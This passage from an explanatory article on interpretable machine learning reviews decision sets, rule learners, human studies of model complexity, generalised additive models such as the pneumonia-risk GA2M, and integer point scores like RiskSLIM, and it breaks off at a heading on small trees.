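4. If a candidate outside the list clearly raises the score, add it and return to step 2. If a favoured rule clearly lowers the score, remove it and return to step 2.
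5. When nothing more changes, draw one last random set with the same probabilities. In a second run, return all the candidates *not* on the favoured list instead. Keep whichever result scores higher.

The result's expected score is at least 2/5 of the best possible score, minus an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of candidates grows. Lakkaraju and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier rule learners, which built their models one rule at a time without this guarantee.

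The guarantee is weak because it applies to the total score, including the constants. No set of rules for the ten patients could score more than 384, and 2/5 of that is about 154, but an empty set scores 372. The overlap constants grow with the square of the number of mined combinations, so an empty set will usually pass the 2/5 mark unless the weight on recall is very large.

The random last step is also hard to reconcile with the short models that Lakkaraju and colleagues report. In the first run, every candidate rule has at least a one-in-three chance of being in the result. A set of 12 rules would therefore be typical only if there were about 36 candidates or fewer, and Lakkaraju and colleagues don't report how many they had. Their published code also includes a deterministic search without this step. Filip and Kliegr found that repeated runs of the random version could return quite different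 sets of rules, which is a drawback in a model that people are supposed to read and rely on.

### Accuracy

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. The first covers 86,152 defendants released on bail, who may stay out of trouble, miss a court date, or commit a non-violent or violent crime. The second covers 21,713 school students, who may graduate on time, graduate late, or drop out. The third covers 150,743 patients with one of six diseases.

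They measured accuracy mainly by AUC, which is roughly the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a class than to a random non-member. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Method | Bail | Students | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision set | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
| Bayesian decision list | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 |
| CBA (a decision list) | 70.68 | 76.02 | 63.03 |
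| CN2 (an older rule learner) | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| Decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| Gradient boosting (50 trees) | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |
| Random forest (50 trees) | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 |

The decision set scores two to three points higher on every dataset than the Bayesian decision list, another method designed to produce short models. It scores one to three points lower than the black boxes. In the abstract, Lakkaraju and colleagues call their models as accurate as the state of the art, but in their tests on the medical data, the decision set did slightly worse than CBA, CN2 and the decision tree. CN2, which dates from 1989, did best on that data, though its score was still closer to chance than to perfect.

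### Measures of readability

For the medical data they also computed five measures of how readable the models should be.

| | Overlap | Uncovered cases | Average rule length | Rules | Classes with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision set | 0.09 | 13% | 3.17 | 12 | 100% |
| Bayesian decision list | 0 | 18% | 8.46 | 11 | 67% |
| CBA | 0 | 14% | 8.60 | 32 | 100% |
| CN2 | 0.12 | 14% | 9.78 | 38 | 100% |

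The decision set does well here partly because the tuning excluded any version that had more than 15 rules or was missing a class. CBA and CN2 had no such limits.

The length measure also assumes part of what the study set out to show. For a decision list, a rule's length includes the conditions of every rule above it, because a reader has to exclude those rules first. Counting each condition once makes the list the shorter of the two medical examples, with 10 conditions against the decision set's 18. CBA's reported average of 8.60 can't be right under the study's definition, because its 32 rules would average 16.5 even with one condition each. One of the headline results, that decision sets have up to 63% shorter rules, comes from this comparison.

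Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the terms of the score in turn and learned new models to find out what each part contributes. Without the precision term, the medical AUC fell from 61.19 to 51.26, hardly better than guessing, and without the recall term it fell to 53.38. Without the class term, the model had no rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer. Removing the overlap terms raised overlap from 0.09 to 0.16 but barely changed the AUC (61.02). Keeping the rules short reduced accuracy more than limiting overlap did. Without the terms for size and length, the AUC rose to 63.64, and the average rule grew from 3.17 to 6.88 conditions.

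### The user study

These measures involve no people. For the user study, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford University. Each student saw either a decision set or a Bayesian decision list learned from the medical data.

Ten questions had true/false answers. A typical one described a patient with a respiratory illness who smokes, and asked whether this was enough to be certain of lung cancer. Under the first decision-set rule above, it isn't, because the description doesn't give the patient's age. Two other questions asked students to describe in their own words which patients have a particular disease according to the rules. Two people marked each description as right or wrong.

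| | Decision set | Bayesian decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True/false questions: correct | 97% | 82% |
| True/false questions: time per question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Descriptions: correct | 81% | 17% |
| Descriptions: time, correct answers only | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Descriptions: words, correct answers only | 31 | 121 |

Students with the decision list often forgot that the earlier rules had to be false for a later rule to apply. Some described one disease in terms of another, writing for example that a patient without a lung-cancer diagnosis probably had depression. Most students in both groups wrote a plain set of possible conditions, which correctly describes a decision set but not a list.

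Students described decision sets correctly far more often than decision lists, at 81% against 17%. Lakkaraju and colleagues understate this result in their introduction, where they call people "three times more accurate" with decision sets, since 81% is nearly five times 17%. The difference in time is less certain. The 47 students wrote 94 descriptions, and the markers agreed on about 84 of them. If the groups were of similar size, only about seven correct descriptions were of the list, and the average of 397 seconds is based on those seven. The published figures don't show how long students took over the incorrect ones. The difference in word count is partly due to the format, since a correct description of a list has to mention the earlier rules. On the true/false questions, the eight-second difference is only about twice its standard error.

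The study also can't show that "else" alone caused the difference, because the two models came from different learning methods and used different conditions, and the list had rules for only four of the six diseases. A cleaner test would present the same conditions with and without "else". The study also compared only one pair of models from one dataset, and the participants already knew how if-then-else statements work. People without that knowledge might do worse with either model.

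The marking may have favoured the decision set as well. A correct description of a list had to respect the "else", but the guidelines don't mention explaining a set's tie-break or default. Participants also never had to work out the model's answer for a fully described patient, a task called forward simulation. A list could do well on that task because the reader can stop at the first rule that applies, whereas someone using a decision set has to keep checking in case another rule gives a different answer.

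### How far the rules stand alone

In the 2016 experiments, the model used its tie-break or default in 14% to 22% of cases, depending on the dataset. In roughly one case in six, then, reading one rule alone does not determine the answer, though Lakkaraju and colleagues call this infrequent. On the medical data, 13% of patients satisfied no rule, so the default accounted for more than half of the cases there that needed a tie-break or default.

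The tie-break also puts the rules back in an order. If the rule with the highest F1 score always wins, the model makes the same predictions as a decision list sorted by F1 score. Filip and Kliegr implement it this way, sorting the rules and using the first one that matches. Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, reserve the name "rule set" for models that settle conflicts by class, and call a model that ranks individual rules a decision list. By that definition, the 2016 models are decision lists with a hidden order. The order matters only when rules that predict different classes overlap, so low overlap does more than the missing "else" to let people read the rules separately.

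Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, make this precise. When a rule applies to a patient, its conditions are enough to guarantee the model's answer if no rule with a different answer can apply at the same time, but may not be otherwise. The 2016 method measures overlap by counting patients in the training data who satisfy both rules, whereas Siala and colleagues ask whether any possible patient could. The lung-cancer and diabetes rules above fail this stricter test even if the training data contains no older smoker with both a respiratory illness and a high enough BMI.

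Siala and colleagues checked rule sets from two widely available programs. In those from Orange, which had 175 rules on average, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different answers could apply to the same case. In those from Boomer, 99% could, because Boomer gets its accuracy by combining many overlapping rules. Siala and colleagues did not test the 2016 method, which penalises overlap. But their results show that a model can consist entirely of short if-then rules even though hardly any of them can be trusted by itself.

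### Running the method on other data

Later researchers had trouble using the 2016 method. According to *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018), the published code was impractically slow with more than 1,000 candidate rules. A later version of that paper, *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021), adds that the comparison covered only datasets with fewer than 900 candidates. On most of these, the method was less accurate than other rule-set learners, even though the researchers picked its weights after seeing the test results, which should have favored it. But they varied only the weights on size and length, so a fuller search might have found better models.

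Filip and Kliegr wrote a version that ran up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original, partly by storing each rule's cover and overlap instead of recomputing them. With 35 candidate rules, it took about four seconds. Lakkaraju and colleagues had reported learning from hundreds of thousands of records in a few minutes. The original datasets weren't public, so Filip and Kliegr tried others of similar size, which neither program could handle. They couldn't explain the discrepancy, but suspected that the search computes the score too many times.

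*QCBA* (2017) describes a procedure that adjusts and prunes rules after they are learned. The procedure made decision sets from a reimplementation of the 2016 method 78% smaller and improved their accuracy by 4% on average.

*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's rules covered only 35% of test cases on average across 12 datasets. On the Adult dataset they covered 6%, yet the model was right 81% of the time. Nearly all of those correct answers must have come from the default, so a person could study every rule and still learn almost nothing about why the model answers as it does. The 2016 experiments had ruled out models that left more than 15% of cases uncovered, and Antony and colleagues do not mention such a limit. The low coverage may therefore be due as much to their tuning as to the method.

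### Newer ways to learn rule sets

Antony and colleagues propose maximising coverage directly. Their program discards candidate rules that are too long or too inaccurate, picks the rule that covers the most cases, removes the rules that overlap too much with it, and repeats. Coverage rose to 97% of cases on average, and accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.85, with about the same number of rules. Antony and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and coverage is the measure they designed the program to maximise.

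Zhang and Gionis's method also penalises overlap but chooses its candidate rules differently. They point out that frequent combinations are often just common features that occur together by chance and are only weakly related to the class. Their program instead samples rules that fit one class well and avoid cases already covered by earlier rules. The set it builds scores at least half as high as the best possible set of sampled rules, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of candidates rather than to the square of that number.

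Another approach avoids conflicts between rules. In a yes/no task, every rule can predict "yes", and the model predicts "no" when no rule applies, so overlapping rules never give conflicting answers. The column-generation work uses this form. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) formulates the problem as minimising the number of "yes" cases that no rule covers, plus one for each time a rule covers a "no" case, while keeping the total complexity of the rules below a limit. For the ten patients above, with "diabetes" as the "yes" answer, the rule "high BMI and at least 60" scores 3, because it misses patients 8 and 9 and wrongly covers patient 4. The shorter rule "at least 60" scores 2. In column generation, the program starts with a few rules and repeatedly searches for a new one that would improve the solution, so it never has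 to list every possible rule.

Other programs can prove that no better model of a given kind exists. CORELS, from 2018, finds the best decision list that can be built from a fixed collection of rules by discarding groups of lists that cannot beat the best one found so far. According to Vidal and Ferry, it handles hundreds of thousands of examples but only a small number of features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) instead translates the search for a decision set into true/false constraints and passes them to a general-purpose solver. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) makes this faster by first listing the useful rules and then choosing the smallest collection that covers the data.

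Better search may not improve accuracy much. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that where researchers can compute the best possible model, simple methods that build a model step by step often find it or come close. An exact method does allow a fair comparison of sets and lists, since poor search puts neither at a disadvantage. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) makes this comparison using the size of the models and of the explanations they give. Sets did better when the model had to fit every training example, but lists did better when it could make some errors in order to be smaller. In the 2016 medical example, too, the list has fewer conditions than the set, although the students who worked with a list from the same data understood it much less well.

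## Which kinds of complexity make a model hard to follow

A learning program can keep a model simple by using *penalties*, which lower a candidate model's score for each extra rule, condition or other complication. Lakkaraju and colleagues' 2016 decision-set method, for example, penalises the number of rules, their length and their overlap. A penalty can exclude more accurate models, so it is worth having only if it makes the result easier to follow. The researchers compared a whole decision set with a whole decision list, so their study can't show which penalties helped the students. Testing that requires varying one kind of complexity at a time.

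### Lines, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, using decision sets they wrote by hand. Some were the rules about an alien's meals mentioned earlier. Others had the same logical structure but said which medicines suited an alien's symptoms, which was meant to feel riskier. Participants answered forward-simulation, verification and counterfactual questions in both settings.

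The researchers varied three things:

- *Size*: a set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the answer part of each line had 2 or 5 terms.
- *New concepts*: a set used 1, 3 or 5 groups of conditions as units. In an example from an earlier version of the experiment, "windy" stands for "checking the news or coughing". A rule can use the name ("if weekend and windy") or spell the concept out ("if weekend and either checking the news or coughing").
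- *Repeated terms*: the conditions that described the alien each appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the set.

Lage and colleagues tested each of these kinds of complexity in one experiment per setting, six in all. They recruited 150 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After exclusions, 367 of the 900 people remained, or 52 to 70 per experiment.

The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of complexity. Where there are two numbers, they come from the two settings.

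| Change | Extra time | Time effect significant in | Extra difficulty (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds | one setting | 0.05 |
| One more term in each answer | 1.6–2.4 seconds | one setting | 0.12 |
| One more concept | 5.9–6.0 seconds | both | 0.18–0.25 |
| Naming concepts instead of spelling them out | 7.9–13.0 seconds | both | 0.12–0.23 |
| One more repeat of each condition | 0.9–1.9 seconds | neither | 0.06–0.07 |

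None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues, who had told participants to put accuracy before speed, think people coped with harder sets by taking longer.

Participants' difficulty ratings mostly rose with their response times. But participants earned a fixed fee, so slow questions lowered their hourly pay, and Lage and colleagues warn that this alone could have made those questions seem harder. The result therefore doesn't establish that researchers can measure how hard a model is to use just by asking people.

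The results were similar in the two settings. Of 21 effects that were significant in at least one setting, 19 clearly had the same direction in both, and the other two were inconclusive in one setting. Lage and colleagues also report the same pattern for all three types of question, but their statistical model estimated a single effect of complexity for all three, so this claim depends on reading the graphs. They also wrote only one decision set for each combination of conditions and reused its structure, with different words, in every task and both settings, so a ten-line set that happened to be awkward would have been awkward in all of them.

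### How firm the ranking is

Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts slow people down most, size slows them down less, and repeated terms have little effect. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of concepts, however, because they designed the questions so that people needed every concept to find the answer but could skim past lines that didn't apply.

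Largely the same team found a different ranking in earlier experiments, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). They recruited 600 people, kept 452, and asked only verification questions. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later experiments. Eight extra lines added 26 to 30 seconds, about as much as four extra concepts (18 to 34 seconds). Accuracy also fell as the sets got longer, though the drop was clear in only one setting. One possible reason for the different ranking is that in the later experiments on size, each input condition appeared three times however long the set was, so a longer set didn't give people more places to look.

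It also seems too early to dismiss repeated terms as a source of difficulty. Narayanan and colleagues found that each repeat slowed people by a little over two seconds, and the effect was significant in one setting. The later estimates are slightly lower but very imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published p-values, extend to about five seconds per repeat in one setting and three in the other. The two sets of experiments are consistent with a real slowdown of a second or two per repeat.

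The most surprising result, which appeared in both, was that people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when a concept was spelled out inside each rule than when it had its own name and definition. The researchers had expected names to help, because they make the rules shorter. But someone who reads "if weekend and windy" has to find the definition of "windy" and then return to the rule. The names were also arbitrary (coughing meant "windy", for example), and in the later experiments each name appeared only twice in the rules. A doctor who reads "hypertension" doesn't have to look it up. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study in which familiar intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. Their own result is a reason not to invent new terms for a model, but it provides little evidence about using terms that readers already know.

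### Counting the steps

Lines and concepts are specific to rule-based models. To compare different types of model, Slack and colleagues counted the total number of arithmetic operations and true/false checks a computer performs to get from an input to an answer.

Consider an invented decision tree with two questions. The first is whether a is above 10, and if it isn't, the answer is "no". If it is, the second question is whether b is above 5, and the answer is "no" if so and "yes" otherwise. For a case with a = 12 and b = 3, the count goes like this:

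1. At the first question, the computer checks whether it has reached an answer, looks up a, and compares 12 with 10. That makes three operations.
2. At the second question, it does the same with b, for another three.
3. It checks again whether it has reached an answer, and reads off "yes". That makes two more.

The total is eight operations. When a = 7, the computer stops after one question and needs only five. In general, the number of operations is three times the number of questions, plus two. Slack and colleagues describe the three operations at each question. Their totals of 17 operations for five levels and 32 for ten imply the extra two.

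Now take a logistic regression on the same two features, with T = 0.2a − 0.5b + 0.1. The same case takes these steps:

1. Multiply 12 by 0.2 and 3 by −0.5, giving 2.4 and −1.5 (two operations).
2. Add these together and then add 0.1, giving T = 1 (two operations).
3. Work out 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−T)) by changing the sign of T, raising 2.7 to that power, adding 1 and dividing. The result is about 0.73 (four operations).
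4. Compare 0.73 with 0.5 and answer "yes" (one operation).

That makes nine operations, and each further feature would add two. Unlike the tree, the regression takes the same number of operations for every case. This count is based on the worksheet participants filled in. Slack and colleagues counted operations with a program that traced the model's code, so their totals for regressions may be higher.

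By this count, the two models are almost equally complex, though most people would surely find the tree easier to follow. Seeing that 12 is more than 10 and raising 2.7 to the power of −1 each count as one operation.

### Trees, regressions and small networks

Slack and colleagues gave each participant a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on data with two to five features, invented so that nobody could use outside knowledge. For each model, participants worked out the answer for one input, then said what it would be after one feature changed, this time without a fresh worksheet. The researchers analysed the answers of 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had genuinely tried.

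| | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Slack and colleagues call a model "locally interpretable" if people do better than chance on both questions. Trees and regressions passed, but the networks failed on the second question. The standard is lenient: if everyone who couldn't run the regression guessed, a score of 64% would mean that only about 27% of people could run it. By the same calculation, 54% could run the tree. Participants had at least finished school, and the regression worksheet told them what to multiply and add.

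People took longer as the number of operations rose, and on some networks they spent more than half an hour. People's accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for trees. The regressions and networks each covered a narrow range of operation counts, and the ranges didn't overlap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that require more than about 100 operations, but only the largest networks required that many.

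Trees were also easier to follow than neural networks in a later experiment. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), people worked out a model's output faster and more accurately from a tree than from a network. They also did better with the tree's content written as a paragraph of text than with the network, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on the diagram.

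The same kind of logic can also be laid out in different ways. In 2011, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision trees, written rules and decision tables, which are grids that list combinations of conditions with the answer for each. Lage and colleagues report that the study's participants, working on a credit-scoring task, preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them. They also mention a 1992 study in which people working on games preferred trees to tables, so the best layout may depend on the task.

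Huysmans and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports that participants given larger models answered less accurately, took longer and felt less confident. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that a model stops being useful in practice beyond some level of complexity, though size mattered less in parts of their study. They don't report what participants already knew about credit, which could have affected the results.

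### When the longer rule is more convincing

Larger models may be harder to use, but Fürnkranz and colleagues found no sign that people prefer shorter rules. They showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that applied to about the same number of cases. The rules concerned traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Participants said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. In two of the four subjects, they weakly preferred the longer rules. The whole project, which also looked at influences other than length, collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people.

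Two rules learned from the mushroom data help show why. The first classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul. The second does so if the mushroom has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The first rule covers 2,160 mushrooms in the data and the second covers 2,192, all of them poisonous. The first is much quicker to apply, but the second describes the mushroom more fully, and Fürnkranz and colleagues think rules like it look more convincing. They also cite work in which medical experts found learned rules more plausible when these came with extra characteristics that the rules didn't need.

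This doesn't contradict the experiments on decision sets, because the participants had a different task. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people which rule they found believable and told them they didn't have to check whether it was correct. Nobody had to apply a rule to a new case. The researchers use *comprehensibility* to mean how few mistakes people make when they apply a model, and *plausibility* to mean how readily people accept it. An extra condition can make a rule more plausible but slower to use.

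The extra plausibility of longer rules may not be desirable. Fürnkranz and colleagues link their results to the *conjunction fallacy*, the error of judging a combination of facts more probable than one of those facts alone. If people accept a rule more readily because of details that don't make it more accurate, they could trust a longer rule more than its accuracy justifies.

A rule's content matters as well as its length. In an earlier study of rules about cities, people gave high ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of life if many events take place there. They gave low ratings to one that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. A program that only counts conditions could not distinguish a sensible condition from an odd one.

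### Letting response times choose the model

Instead of guessing which properties help people, a researcher can measure how quickly people use each model and let the measurements guide the choice. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, built a method that does this. It looks for the model M with the highest value of

p(X | M) × p(M)

where the first factor is high if M fits the data X well. The second factor, called a *prior*, normally expresses a preference that the researcher has written down in advance, such as a preference for small trees. Here it comes from people. For each input, the model scores

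longest allowed time − average time people take to predict its answer

or zero if people take longer than allowed. If the limit is 60 seconds and people take 25 on average, the score is 35. The prior is proportional to the average of these scores over a sample of inputs.

Testing hundreds of models on people would be far too expensive, so the method tests only a few:

1. A program trains many different models and keeps those that reach a chosen accuracy. For the human experiments, it trained 500 decision trees on each of two datasets.
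2. People predict the answers of one tree on eight inputs, and the researchers record the average time.
3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the times for all the untested trees, on the assumption that trees relying on similar features take similar times. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. The program picks the tree with the lowest value of predicted time minus uncertainty, and people test that one next.

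Subtracting the uncertainty makes the program more likely to explore. Suppose it predicts 20 seconds for one tree, give or take 1, and 22 seconds for another, give or take 5. It tests the second tree because that one might take only 17 seconds.

Lage and colleagues ran ten rounds with graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. Nine people worked with trees that identify poisonous mushrooms, and seven with trees that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Response times fell over the rounds, and accuracy stayed above 85%. The method arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features on the income data.

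Lage and colleagues take this as a hint that different properties matter for different datasets, but the differences weren't statistically significant and there was only one run on each dataset. The same people also did every round, so practice could explain some of the improvement. To check, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person got only about two seconds faster.

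The method needs consistent participants. In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, people averaged 31.6 seconds with a tree that had medium-length paths and 30.9 with one that had long paths. Each average had a standard error of two to three seconds, so the pilot couldn't show which tree was easier. A full run with samples of that size would have cost about $1,000. Lage and colleagues recommend testing with the people who will use the model, who are likely to be more patient and to know the subject.

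Researchers can also use human tests to tune a single setting. In *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019), people had to pick the model's answer from two options. They did better as one of the model's settings rose to between 100 and 150, and worse as it rose further. Another version of the model, which needed no human testing, did consistently well but fell slightly short of the best result.

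### What to penalise

A penalty on the number of rules has the most direct support. Each extra line took readers one to four seconds longer, depending on the experiment, and a designer can weigh that time against the accuracy an extra rule brings. A few seconds may matter more when a nurse uses the model for every patient than when someone consults it once a week.

The experiments by Lage and colleagues give little support for penalising the number of conditions in each rule. They made lines longer by lengthening the answer part, because people could scan the conditions quickly. In an ordinary classifier, the answer is a single class, such as "diabetes", so their finding about line length hardly applies. The 2016 method's length penalty counts conditions, which these experiments didn't vary on their own. The results on plausibility suggest that cutting conditions may even make some rules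 less convincing.

Lage and colleagues found that repeated terms had little effect, but this is no reason to drop the penalty on overlap between rules. They suggest that researchers have put too much effort into keeping rules separate from one another, treating a penalty on overlap as equivalent to a penalty on repeated terms. Rules overlap when they can apply to the same case, whether or not they share terms. The rules "smoker and under 40" and "smoker and over 60" share a term but can never apply to the same patient, while "smoker" and "over 60" share no terms and may apply to thousands of the same patients. When two overlapping rules give different answers, the reader needs a tie-break to know what the model will do, and the experiments on repeated terms didn't test how people handle such conflicts.

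For decision trees, it may be better to penalise the number of questions a typical case passes through than the size of the whole tree. If a tree settles 90% of cases after two questions and the rest after ten, the average case takes 10.4 operations by Slack and colleagues' count. A tree that settles every case after five questions takes 17, even though its longest path is half as long. The first tree would be quicker to follow in most cases, but the one case in ten that takes 32 operations might include the patients a doctor most needs to check. If so, limiting the longest path would make more sense than limiting the average.

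## Additive models, point scores and small trees

Besides lists and sets of rules, interpretable models include generalised additive models, which are collections of graphs; point scores, which are short tables of whole numbers; and decision trees, which are charts of yes/no questions. Researchers have found ways to make all three more accurate, and some argue that models like these should replace black boxes wherever the stakes are high.

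### Additive models

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, so ten more years of age always change the total by the same amount, whether the patient is 30 or 80. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Here x1 to xn are the features, β0 is a constant, and each f is a *shape function*, the curve for one feature. For a yes/no question, E[y] is the probability p of "yes", and g turns it into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The same formula as in logistic regression turns the total back into a probability.

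Raising a whole curve by 1 and lowering β0 by 1 changes no prediction. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) gives the usual remedy, which is to shift each curve so that its average over the population is zero. A point above zero then means that the feature value there raises the prediction compared with the average.

The *explainable boosting machine* is a GAM that learns its curves through many small corrections. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) describes the training, which goes roughly like this:

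1. Start with every curve flat at zero.
2. Take one feature, such as age, and compare the current predictions with the true answers. Fit a small decision tree to the errors, using only questions about age.
3. Multiply the tree's outputs by a very small number, the learning rate, and add the result to the age curve.
4. Do the same for the next feature with the errors that remain, and so on through all the features.
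5. Return to the first feature and repeat for many rounds.

Suppose a model predicts how long patients stay in hospital, and its current predictions are two days too short for patients over 70 and one day too long for everyone else. The tree for age splits at 70 and outputs +2 and −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the age curve rises by 0.02 above 70 and falls by 0.01 below it. Because the steps are small, the order in which the program fits the features hardly matters. If age and the number of other illnesses carry much the same information, the program doesn't assign the whole effect to whichever it fitted first.

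A plain GAM can't represent a drug that harms only older patients, because the drug's term is the same at every age. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) report that plain GAMs are significantly less accurate than more complex models that allow such interactions. They therefore added terms for selected pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps, to make a model known as a GA2M. The training algorithm first learns the single-feature curves, then ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the best few.

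### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the asthma case mentioned earlier in more detail. The case comes from a 1990s project that tested machine learning for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate rule-learning program had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern.

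The researchers knew ways to correct a network's handling of asthma, such as leaving that feature out, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns might need correcting. They chose logistic regression, in which they could change the asthma weight by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and a death rate of about 11%. The model had 46 single-feature curves and terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible feature pairs. They trained it on 100 random resamples of the data, then averaged the curves and drew error bars showing how much each varied.

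The age curve is at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and climbs to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. On a log-odds scale, that difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. To get a prediction, a reader finds the patient's position on every curve and adds the heights to a constant. For an 87-year-old with asthma and high blood urea, suppose the constant is −2.1, age adds 0.35, urea adds 0.5, asthma subtracts 0.2, and everything else cancels out (only the age figure is from the real model). The total is −1.45, or a 19% risk of death. If a doctor flattens the asthma curve to zero, the risk becomes 22%.

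Asthma again lowered the predicted risk in the new model, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the reason is again that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. The old rule-learning program had produced no rule about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody in the 1990s had noticed those patterns, according to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

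Some features of the graphs come from record-keeping. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset contains no heart rates in that range. Hospital staff had apparently treated them all as normal, and 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0. A reader could mistake the flat section for a finding about normal heart rates.

Whether the asthma curve needs repair depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive, while a doctor wants to know who needs that care. A repaired model may score slightly worse on the test data because that data contains the same pattern.

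*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that when features are correlated, more than one set of curves can describe the same behaviour. Flattening the asthma curve may therefore leave some of the problem in place if another curve, such as the one for chronic lung disease, includes part of the same effect.

### Point scores

Few doctors would add up 56 graph readings at a bedside, but they can add up a few whole numbers. Here is an invented score for the risk of dying from pneumonia:

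| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 75 or over | 1 |
| High blood urea | 1 |
| Confusion | 1 |
| Cancer | 2 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

An 80-year-old with high blood urea, no confusion and no cancer has 2 points, which means a 27% risk. The risks in the second table come from the logistic formula with a constant of −3, so this patient's total is 2 − 3 = −1.

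A common way to build a score is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Suppose three features each have a weight of 1.4, which rounds to 1. With a constant of −3, a patient with all three has a 77% risk before rounding and a 50% risk after it. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) warns that rounding can damage *calibration*, the match between stated risks and actual death rates, in ways that are hard to fix. The method it introduces, RiskSLIM, searches for good whole-number weights directly. It minimises

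(1/N) × Σ log(1 + e^(−y × s)) + C × (number of features with a non-zero weight)

where the sum runs over N patients, s is a patient's total including the constant, and y is 1 if the patient died and −1 otherwise. Every weight must be a whole number within a small range, such as −5 to 5.

The first part, called the logistic loss, is small when the model gives a high probability to what happened. For the 80-year-old, it is 0.31 if she survives and 1.31 if she dies. The second part is a penalty of C for each feature used. If C is 0.01, adding a feature is worthwhile only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01.

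RiskSLIM grew out of SLIM, a method described in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015). SLIM minimises the number of wrong answers instead of the logistic loss, so it is better suited to making a yes/no decision than to estimating a risk. Designers can also impose conditions on the model. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of an "either-or" condition on two features.

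Whole-number weights make the best score much harder to find, because a program can't gradually adjust them towards the best values. RiskSLIM uses a solver that repeatedly divides up the possibilities and rules out parts that can't contain the best answer. *FasterRisk* (2022) calls scalability RiskSLIM's major challenge and presents a faster method, which returns a collection of scores for the user to choose from.

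### Small trees

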